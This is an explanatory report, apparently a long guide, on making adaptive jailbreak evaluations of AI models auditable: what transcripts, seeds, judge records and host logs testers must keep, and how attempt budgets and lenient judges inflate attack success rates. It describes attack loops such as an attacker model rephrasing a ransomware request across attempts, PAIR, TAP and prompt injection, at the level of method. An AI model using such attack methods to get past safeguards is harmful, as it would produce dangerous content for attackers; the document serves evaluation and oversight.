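# The records an adaptive AI evaluation must keep to be independently auditable

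## Why running an adaptive evaluation again does not verify it

An adaptive evaluation is a test of an AI model in which each new input depends on how the model answered the earlier ones. Testers often use one to find out whether a model will help with something it should refuse, such as writing ransomware, if someone keeps rephrasing the request. The test usually involves three AI models. The attacker model writes and revises the inputs, the target model answers them, together with any safeguards around it, and the judge model scores the answers using written instructions called the judge prompt. The main result is normally the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one counted attempt succeeded.

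In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker composes the test during the run, so a second run takes a different path and often ends with a different score. Someone who doubts the first score cannot check it by repeating the test and has to rely on the records the tester kept of the first run.

### One request, up to fifty attempts

Suppose a tester publishes a report saying that an attacker had up to 50 attempts on each of 200 harmful requests and succeeded on 12 of them. The attack success rate is 6%.

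The evaluation runs as a loop. The scaffold, the software that passes messages between the models and counts the attempts, gives the attacker the first request on the list, such as a request for ransomware. The attacker wraps it in a story about a security course and sends it to the target. The target declines, and the judge gives the refusal a low score. The scaffold returns the refusal and the score to the attacker, which drops the course story and poses as a worried administrator. The loop continues until the judge's score crosses a threshold, which counts as a success, or until the attacker has used its 50 attempts. Then the scaffold moves to the next request.

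*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. One of the methods, PAIR, rewrote each prompt up to 12 times in each of 8 parallel streams and stopped early if it succeeded. Another, TAP, grew a tree of candidate prompts and pruned the weak branches using scores computed during the attack. Anthropic gave its attacker even more freedom in tests for the Claude Opus 5 system card, published in July 2026. It ran about 3,200 sessions per model, in which an "investigator" model could simulate users and tools and could rewind or restart a conversation, so one session might contain dozens of conversations.

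Alongside the adaptive attacks, Franco applied six static disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play framings, to each of 7,826 requests. Anyone with the requests and the disguises could reproduce this fixed list of 46,956 inputs without seeing any answers. No such list exists for the adaptive attacks until the run is over. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) treats fixed and adaptive tests as different instruments. It reports 793 fixed test episodes in its main results and leaves out 158 in which the attack escalated in response to earlier resistance, even though both sets produced a success rate of zero.

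Publishing an adaptive evaluation's configuration helps outsiders verify its results, but it is not enough. Bloom, an evaluation tool from Anthropic, produces different scenarios on each run from the same configuration file, and the company asks users to cite that file with every score. An outsider can learn from the file how the tester generated the scenarios, but not which ones the target faced.

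### What a second run measures

"Rerun" here means repeating the whole evaluation from the start. A rerun requires the fewest records of any check: the request list, the scaffold, the settings, and access to the same attacker, target and judge. However, it also provides the least evidence about the published number.

Running an adaptive evaluation again does not verify it, in part because language models choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing, bounds the chance that two runs match. If a run contains L randomly sampled decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice, then two runs agree throughout with probability at most κ to the power L. With κ at 0.95 and 100 decisions, that limit is about 0.6%. The question arose because two customers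 had complained that scanning unchanged code again, with an unchanged model, gave a different number of findings.

Experiments show that repeated runs can differ in both path and score. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), one model attacked the same target 100 times and took 98 different paths. Scores vary less than paths, but still too much to help an auditor much. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) ran an AI agent twice, under identical settings, on 100 tasks that involved reproducing known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent completed 56 tasks in the first run and 52 in the second. It completed 11 tasks only in the first run and seven only in the second, so the results of 18 tasks changed even though the total fell by only four.

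In the example of 12 successes out of 200 requests, if the requests succeed or fail independently and the expected count is 12, the standard deviation of the count is at most the square root of 200 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 3.4. A second run with 7 or 17 successes would not be unusual, so a rerun would be unlikely to expose a tester who saw 17 successes and reported 12.

A very different count, say 60, would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show that the tester had misreported anything. The target may have changed since the first run, because companies can alter the models they host. *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, pins its software environments and publishes its random seeds, but still warns that a repeat should match distributions and success rates "rather than individual trajectories". The attacker may have changed too. Franco used one attacker for the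 first two targets and a newer one for the third, some months later, and therefore describes the result as a comparison of target-and-attacker pairs. An outsider may also lack access to the original attacker. One of Anthropic's two investigators was a "helpful-only" variant of its Opus 4.8 model, which had minimal safety training and which an auditor could use only with the company's permission.

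A rerun is still the right way to check the general claim that a target of this kind gives in to roughly 6% of such requests under this kind of pressure, and several reruns are better than one. But the published sentence describes what happened in one particular run, and a new run is weak evidence of what happened in the original.

### Replay and rescoring

Two other checks use the tester's records. In a replay, the auditor sends the recorded inputs to the recorded model version again and compares the outputs. The attacker is not run again, which removes most of the variation between runs. The auditor needs every input exactly as the target received it, including the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and any tool results, plus the sampling settings and the model version. If the target again produces working ransomware from attempt 31, the recorded success was very probably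 genuine. If it refuses, the auditor has learned less, because a single refusal is also consistent with a target that produces the ransomware one time in five.

An evaluation also cannot be run again once the model it tested is unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a team's audit of its own earlier results, reports that one of the models involved can no longer be queried.

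Rescoring leaves the target alone altogether. The auditor applies the same judge, or another one, to the stored responses. This needs the full responses, the judge's name and version, the judge prompt, and the rule that turns scores into a count. It works even after the company has withdrawn the target, and it can be exact where the scoring involves no fresh sampling. *RAMP* (2026), a study of how evaluators read answers out of models that take images and text, recomputed 16,140 decisions from saved scores across 23 runs, and every one matched. (The paper calls this a replay, but no model answered anything again.)

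Franco's study shows how much rescoring can change an attack's measured success rate. A fast scorer steered the attacks and determined when to stop, and a panel of judge models later reviewed everything it flagged. In the June 2026 version, which used three judges and a majority vote, TAP succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 901 of the 7,826 requests, or 11.5%. For a revision, Franco replaced the panel with five judges and required four votes, and the count fell to 667, or 8.5%. But for PAIR against another target, Fable 5, the count rose from 162 to 177. Because Franco kept each judge's verdict separately, readers can also see what other voting rules would have given. With two of the attack methods pooled, the rate for Opus 4.8 ranges from 10.39% if one vote out of five is enough to 1.37% if all five judges must agree.

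The stored responses have to be complete for this to work. When Franco read a sample of unanimous verdicts, about a fifth of the responses opened with what looked like a refusal or a lecture and then supplied the harmful content. An auditor with only the opening lines would have reversed those verdicts.

However much text the tester stores, an auditor cannot fully correct for the first scorer's errors. The panel saw only the responses that the first scorer had flagged, so it could reject false successes but could not find missed ones. An auditor could find those by judging the unflagged responses as well, if the tester kept them. But the first scorer also decided when the loop stopped. The panel confirmed only 15.5% of the PAIR successes that the first scorer flagged against Opus 4.8. In the rejected cases, the loop may have stopped on a harmless answer with attempts remaining, and an auditor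 cannot rescore attempts that the attacker never made.

### Who counts as independent

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define verification in *Frontier AI Auditing* as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They want independent third parties to do it, and do not consider a company's internal audit team independent enough on its own. They also ask auditors to document their work so that another auditor could reproduce the approach and verify the results, and they list model output logs among the things a company may have to hand over.

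An audit of an adaptive evaluation is independent if the auditor did not run the test and does not rely only on the tester's summary of it. The second condition is easy to miss when a release includes a lot of material. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of judge-based scoring, comes with its analysis scripts, judge prompt and summary tables, but without the raw model answers or the scores for individual samples. According to its appendix, the release "does not permit independent recomputation". The stored scores for *RAMP* are sufficient for recomputation, but the team did the recomputing itself, so the perfect match shows only that an independent check is possible.

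### Turning the sentence into an auditable claim

The records an auditor should demand depend on exactly what the tester is claiming. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when four things are specified before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records, which must be obtainable from named writers, and the decision rule. They adapted this definition from professional assurance, where a practitioner asks before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

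Their definition allows three verdicts. In their example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one email broke the policy, even if many other records are missing. If the breach is itself an absence, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for the period. The claim is supported only if evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one conformed. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

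Zhao and colleagues wrote this for claims about agents at work in an organisation, so it needs some adjustment for evaluations. They do cover one evaluation claim, about a benchmark of 1,187 fixed agent configurations. To verify it, they ask for a rerun with every software version pinned, and their own rerun reproduced the output byte for byte in about a second. An adaptive evaluation can't be verified this way, so auditors have to rely on its records.

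The sentence about 200 requests does badly against the four elements because it gives no model version, judge, stopping rule or record. The word "succeeded" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the scorer inside the loop flagged a response or that a later review confirmed it. About 2 of 12 flagged successes would survive review at the rate Franco found for PAIR against Opus 4.8.

An auditor could check a version such as "Between 1 and 14 September 2026, under protocol version 1, the attacker made at most 50 attempts on each of the 200 listed requests against the named target version, and the named judge scored at least one response as a success for exactly 12 of those requests." The worksheet for this claim, modelled on the one Zhao and colleagues fill in for the email claim, could look like this.

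| Element | Entry for the 200-request claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Protocol version 1, fixed before the run: versions of the target, its safeguards, the attacker and the judge; judge prompt; score that counts as success; stop at the first success or after 50 attempts |
| Actions and period | Every attempt on the 200 listed requests, 1–14 September 2026, including aborted and restarted runs |
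| Records and writers | Request list and protocol (the tester, with a dated copy held by an outside party); transcripts with full responses, scores and stopping reasons (the tester's scaffold); log of calls received (the company hosting the target) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the transcripts cover every call in the host's log, follow the protocol and yield 12; contradicted by one authenticated 51st attempt or 13th success; otherwise undecidable |
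| Out of reach | Whether a better attacker would have succeeded more often; whether the judge's idea of harm is the right one |

The decision rule differs from the original because the claim here is a count, whereas Zhao and colleagues define their verdicts for claims that every action met a policy. Like theirs, the rewritten claim is narrower than the published sentence, and it may disappoint readers who want to know whether the target is safe in general.

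The worksheet includes the host's log because the scaffold belongs to the tester, and even an unaltered transcript file can omit attempts. The auditor can first check for missing attempts by using the stopping rule to estimate how many calls the host should have received. The 188 failed requests should account for 9,400 attempts, at 50 each, and the 12 successful ones for between 12 and 600, so the log should show between 9,412 and 10,000 calls, apart from technical retries. A log showing 14,000 would need an explanation. When a developer tests its own model on its own servers, both records come from the same company, so the comparison is weaker evidence unless a team outside the testers' control keeps the host's log.

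A tester who kept only the 12 successful transcripts could show, at best, that those responses exist. An auditor could not determine whether the other 188 requests failed fifty times each, and would have to cite the 9,400 missing attempt records as the reason.

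## Replaying a model's answers from a recorded seed

Suppose an auditor replays attempt 31 from the 200-request example, in which the target wrote working ransomware. If the same input and settings always produced the same text, one replay would confirm or refute the recorded answer. Testers often record a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random number generator, hoping to make answers repeatable, but on most servers a seed alone does not guarantee the same text.

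### One thousand identical requests

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The lab generated 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. The model still gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

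All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model was giving Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 split further at later tokens.

When the company switched to code that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. This code was slower, though the company had made little effort to optimise it. On a smaller model running on one GPU, a thousand short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

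### Why temperature zero leaves differences

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. The software then uses a random number to pick the token. One simple method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same text. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At zero the software picks that token, so the seed has no effect.

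Both procedures assume that the scores come out the same each time. They often differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

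The order of additions depends on how busy the server is. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. With a large batch, it can keep the whole GPU occupied by giving each long sum to a single processor core. With a small batch, the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals, which groups the additions differently and changes the rounding. An auditor's replay may well reach the server when it is less busy than it was during the original call.

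The post reports that a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave the same result to the last bit. It therefore rejects, for ordinary use of language models, the common explanation that answers vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. In principle, an auditor who recreated the whole batch on the same hardware and software would get the original answer, but the batch contains other customers' requests, which the tester never sees.

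These rounding differences change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied or the random number falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then overlapping. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, the texts diverged almost immediately, because the model bases each new token on everything it has already written.

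*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how server load affects a test score by giving two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load. One model's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an auditor comparing only total scores would have seen almost no difference. The other model's wording changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

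### From one word to a different attack

Maths problems are independent of each other, so a changed answer affects only one item. In an adaptive evaluation, a changed answer can also change everything the attacker sends afterwards. Suppose the target refuses attempt 3 in two runs, saying in one that it won't encrypt someone else's files and in the other that it won't write malware. The attacker might respond in the first run by claiming to own the files, and in the second by asking for a backup tool without mentioning malware. The target would then receive different prompts at attempt 4, and one run could succeed at attempt 31 while the other uses up all 50 attempts.

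*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that fixes software, both on the same task at temperature zero. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be and inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and completed the task.

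That study ran several agents ten times each, under fixed settings, on 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between runs (for one agent, from a median of token 5 to token 56) but did not make the scores steadier. One agent's success rate at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

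As in *Patch-to-PoC*, an overall score can stay stable across runs while the results on individual items change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding-agent configuration five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of configurations finished their task in some repeated runs but not in others, and this share ranged from 18% to 72% across four tasks.

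Refusals also vary, and they are closer to what an attack test measures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent harmful prompts to several models with five different seeds. At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, 5–12% of prompts got a refusal with some seeds and compliance with others, rising to 12–24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes were noise from the judge, including at least 9 of the 81 recorded for one model at temperature zero.

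If the model produces a different word during a replay, the rest of that response can change, but the rest of the attack stays the same because the replay uses the recorded inputs.

### What a seed can fix

A seed is most useful for the parts of an evaluation that the tester controls. It can reproduce the order of the requests and their split into practice and final-test sets, though saving the resulting lists is safer because a later version of the software might shuffle differently. It can also reproduce the attacker's word choices if the tester runs the attacker on its own hardware with batch-invariant software, which prevents other requests in a batch from affecting an answer.

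Xin and colleagues write the output of a model as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, and D the deployment, including the serving software and the type and arrangement of GPUs. T here is a set of fixed choices about how the GPU does its arithmetic, and B is the state of the batch. Batch-invariant software removes the effect of B, so a tester who records the other five can reproduce the output. With their system, all 512 seeded answers at temperature 1 came back bit for bit when the surrounding batch changed. The guarantee holds only within one deployment, so an auditor with a different kind of GPU should not expect a match.

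Deterministic inference now slows a model down less than it used to. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, within weeks of the Thinking Machines Lab post. In early tests by Gond and colleagues, requiring one of 11 simultaneous requests to be deterministic cut the output of the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15–324% more output than batch-invariant methods. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reduced the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of standard software, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. Speed is no longer a strong objection for testers who run open models on their own machines.

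In the same tests, SGLang's deterministic mode still failed to reproduce seeded answers whenever another request in the batch used temperature zero or a different sampling rule. A tester who runs the attacker at temperature 1 and the judge at temperature zero on one server would create that mixture. The scaffold should derive a separate seed for each attempt, because if the whole run draws on one stream of random numbers, a single retry after a network error can use up an extra number and shift every later choice.

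| Source of variation | Does a seed fix it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Request order and data splits | Yes | The resulting lists, as well as the seed |
| Attacker's wording on the tester's own hardware | Yes, for the same target reply and with batch-invariant software | Seed for each attempt, weights, software build, GPU type and number |
| Rounding on a hosted target | No | Full responses, and token probabilities if available |
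| A provider changing or rerouting the model | No | Exact model identifier, provider, settings, and time of each call |
| A provider retiring the model | No | Full transcripts, and the announced retirement date |

### Hosted models

Most tests of leading models go through a company's API, where the tester controls very little of this. In 2023 OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only a best effort at making answers repeatable. It also provided a "system fingerprint" that changed when the company altered its servers, which it said might happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the older interface now marked the setting as deprecated and the newer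 one did not have it.

Some companies have withdrawn the temperature setting too. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the October 2026 version of its API. An outside auditor using these interfaces cannot request temperature zero.

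A model's name does not always identify exactly which model answered. OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at new versions in August, October and November 2026, and the name "gpt-5.6" refers to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A tester should record the most specific identifier available, such as o3-2025-04-16, which includes a date. A model's behaviour can also change when its name does not. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. An auditor can tell whether a call came before or after the fix only if the log includes the time of every call.

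The provider matters because several companies may host the same model with different software or numerical precision (how many digits the computer keeps). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* also notes this risk. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found significant differences in responses when it varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version, even at temperature zero with a common 16-bit format. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were especially sensitive. A tester using a hosted model often can't find out the precision, and should then log it as unknown.

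The record of each call should include the reasoning effort, the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI lets users change this setting partway through a conversation with GPT-6 Astra, so a single value recorded for the whole run may be wrong for some attempts. With its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI also changed how the API keeps earlier reasoning when a user edits the start of a conversation, which could affect attackers that rewind a conversation and auditors who replay one from the middle.

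Model retirement sets a deadline for any replay. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but says it may give as little as two weeks for previews. The original GPT-5 and o3 versions are due to shut down on 11 December 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September and withdrew the model on 30 November. Opus 4.8, one of the models Franco attacked, should remain available until at least 28 May 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, and it has committed to preserving the weights. It could therefore replay an old test for an auditor if it also keeps the serving software and suitable hardware.

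An auditor can learn much more from a replay if the tester logged each token's probability during the original run. With the model's weights, the auditor can feed the recorded answer back into the model, compute each token's probability given the recorded text before it, and compare the results with the log. If two candidates for token 103 of a 1,000-token answer were nearly tied, this comparison would show one small discrepancy, whereas generating the answer again and comparing the text could give a mismatch at nearly all of the 897 tokens that follow.

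*DiFR* (2025) uses a related idea to check whether a provider ran the model it promised. One version compares tokens using a shared seed and can detect a wrong configuration from 5,000–10,000 tokens. Because it evaluates those tokens as a group, it could not verify one short response such as attempt 31. A second version compares the model's internal activations, needs no seed, and can detect some deviations from a single token. Neither version cryptographically proves which model answered, and both require more cooperation from the provider than an ordinary API customer can expect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returns no token probabilities.

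### Exact replay or repeated runs

An auditor can fairly demand an exact replay when the tester, or a developer testing its own model, controls the weights and the deployment and says the output is reproducible. The replay should then match the original output bit for bit, and any mismatch needs an explanation. If the tester used ordinary serving software, a mismatch is expected and is not evidence of misconduct.

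For a hosted model, the auditor can send the recorded input many times and count the successes. If the target produces the ransomware one time in five, all 20 replays will fail only about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power 20). Twenty refusals would therefore be good evidence that the present system rarely gives that answer. To extend that conclusion to the system the tester used, the auditor would need records of the model version and the provider's changes.

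For general claims, which call for several reruns, the tester should report the spread of results alongside the average. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs needed on each side:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 percentage points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

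Even a thousand reruns might not expose a tester who saw 17 successes and published 12. If the reruns average 17 successes, and the requests succeed independently and with similar probability, the standard deviation of a single run is about 3.9. The published figure would then be only 1.3 standard deviations below the average, which chance could explain.

The reruns would be far more informative if each request tended to give the same result each time. If the same 17 requests succeeded in every rerun and the other 183 never did, a published count of 12 would be very hard to explain on an unchanged system. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, also distinguishes agents that always fail on the same tasks from agents that fail on different tasks each time. It recommends that evaluators report the variation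 for each task as well as the average. For an attack test, that means publishing how often each of the 200 requests succeeded across the runs.

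## Attack success rates that change with the attempt count and the judge

A tester can double an attack success rate without changing the target, by allowing the attacker more attempts or using a more lenient judge. Three recent studies measured these effects, and most of what a tester has to record about an attempt and its score follows from their results.

### Best of 392 against one

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug, that result is evidence about how other patients would do on it. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated, here the survival rate among those other patients, the estimand. In an attack test, the estimand is the probability that a harmful request of a certain kind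 will succeed, under stated conditions and by the tester's intended definition of success.

Comparing two success rates makes sense if the quantities they estimate are comparable, which the study calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately, which it calls measurement validity. Some published comparisons of attacks resemble comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, while a rival method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Their method drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 generation settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG got one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

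Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how the extra tries affected the success rate. They took 100 harmful requests and drew 49 responses to each one under every setting. When they counted one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, and a small chance on each try can become a large one over 49 tries.

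In a further test, the team sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, unchanged, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

### Success within k attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is

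1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, one attempt gives 1% and fifty give about 39.5%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

The formula applies to one request at a time. Using the average p for a whole list overestimates the number of successes if the requests differ in difficulty. For example, if 200 requests each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 79 will succeed within fifty attempts each. If 20 of them have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but only about 20 will succeed. If two always succeed and the rest never do, the average is again 1%, and two will succeed regardless of the number of attempts.

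Developers' published figures show the same flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Attacks on Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rates are lower, probably because some test cases were much harder than others.

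Anthropic's system card for the next version, Opus 4.6, gave rates by attempt count, environment and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in one setting the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards on, it was 57.1% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the model's attack success rate.

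Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for differences between requests by assuming that the per-attempt chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

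where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter a determines how quickly further attempts raise the rate, and it is small when many requests have almost no chance. From 100 attempts per request, the team predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One attack that trailed another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Fitting such a curve takes the number of attempts and successes for each request, so a tester who saves only the overall rate makes the calculation impossible.

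### When attempts depend on each other

Feng and colleagues assume that repeated attempts on a request are independent. In an adaptive evaluation they are not, because the attacker writes attempt 31 after reading the target's answers to the first 30. There is no single p to put into the formula. A more general version still works. Let h_t be the chance that attempt t succeeds on a request for which every earlier attempt has failed. Then

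P(success within k) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_k)

This reduces to the simple formula if every h equals p. An attacker that learns from refusals makes h rise. Suppose h starts at 0.1% and gains 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, reaching 5% on the fiftieth. The chance of success within fifty attempts is then about 73%, but the simple formula gives about 5% if p is set to the first attempt's 0.1%. h can also fall, for example if the attacker keeps returning to an approach that has already failed. Across a whole list of requests, h tends to fall even if the attacker doesn't do this, because the easier requests succeed early and leave the harder ones. The simple formula can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the chance of success.

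An auditor with a complete attempt log does not need to assume anything about h. For each attempt number, the auditor divides the number of requests that succeeded on that attempt by the number still running. If five of the 12 successes in the 200-request example came within the first ten attempts, the success rate at a budget of ten was 2.5%, which the auditor can compare with another tester's ten-attempt result.

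This shortcut works only if the attacker would have made the same first ten attempts under a budget of ten. Those attempts might have differed if the attacker's instructions mentioned the budget or if the scaffold divided the attempts among parallel searches. The auditor therefore needs the attacker's version and full prompts, and a record of which search each attempt belonged to.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing how many attempts each attack gets can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The paper compared eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. On one model, a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests with five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both attacks were allowed at most five responses, which left the rewriting attack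 with a single search, its rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of those two changes. The response limit also did not equalize the number of model calls, because the rewriting attack used extra calls to revise and check its prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at the serving software's default temperature. Their strictest evaluator found no successes when the model answered each request once, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of them. An adaptive attack may therefore outperform a single plain request largely because it gets more tries. A tester who claims that adaptation made the difference should give the unmodified requests the same number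 of tries and keep those transcripts too.

### Fifty chances for the judge to be wrong

The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. After fifty attempts per request, it will flag at least one response to about 22% of requests, even if no attack worked. On a list of 200 requests, that is about 44 false successes.

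A much smaller error rate could account for the published 12 successes. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.12% of harmless responses, or about one in 800, would be expected to produce 12 false successes against a target that never complied. To rule this out by testing the judge, a reviewer would have to check about 2,400 harmless responses without finding a false alarm, because the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate after n such checks is roughly 3/n. People can read the 12 flagged responses far more quickly, provided the tester has kept them in full for an auditor.

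Judge errors are often not independent. A judge that reacts to the subject of a request may make the same mistake on most of the fifty attempts at one request and on none of the attempts at others. It will then flag fewer than 22% of the requests. Feedback may instead make false alarms more common during the attack than during the judge's validation, because an attacker that receives the judge's scores can drift towards answers the judge overrates.

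*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses produced by five kinds of attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on a very large number of samples. Multiplying each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful, gave that same attack the lowest rate. People also did not consistently find responses more harmful as the attacks progressed.

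Using one model both to guide an attack and to score the result makes such errors harder to detect. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for an attack called PAP, scored the intermediate attempts of PAIR, and was the final evaluator for every attack. It counted 79 successes in 150 cases for PAP, the most for any attack, whereas a separate classifier counted ten. For PAIR, Qwen3-30B counted 31 successes and the classifier counted 69. Because only the PAP difference is consistent with favouritism, the experiment cannot show whether the shared role inflated the scores, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say that it did. They recommend using a separate final evaluator where possible, as in Franco's study, and disclosing the shared role otherwise. In either case, the log should show which judge produced each score and whether the attacker saw that score.

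### Eight evaluators, the same responses

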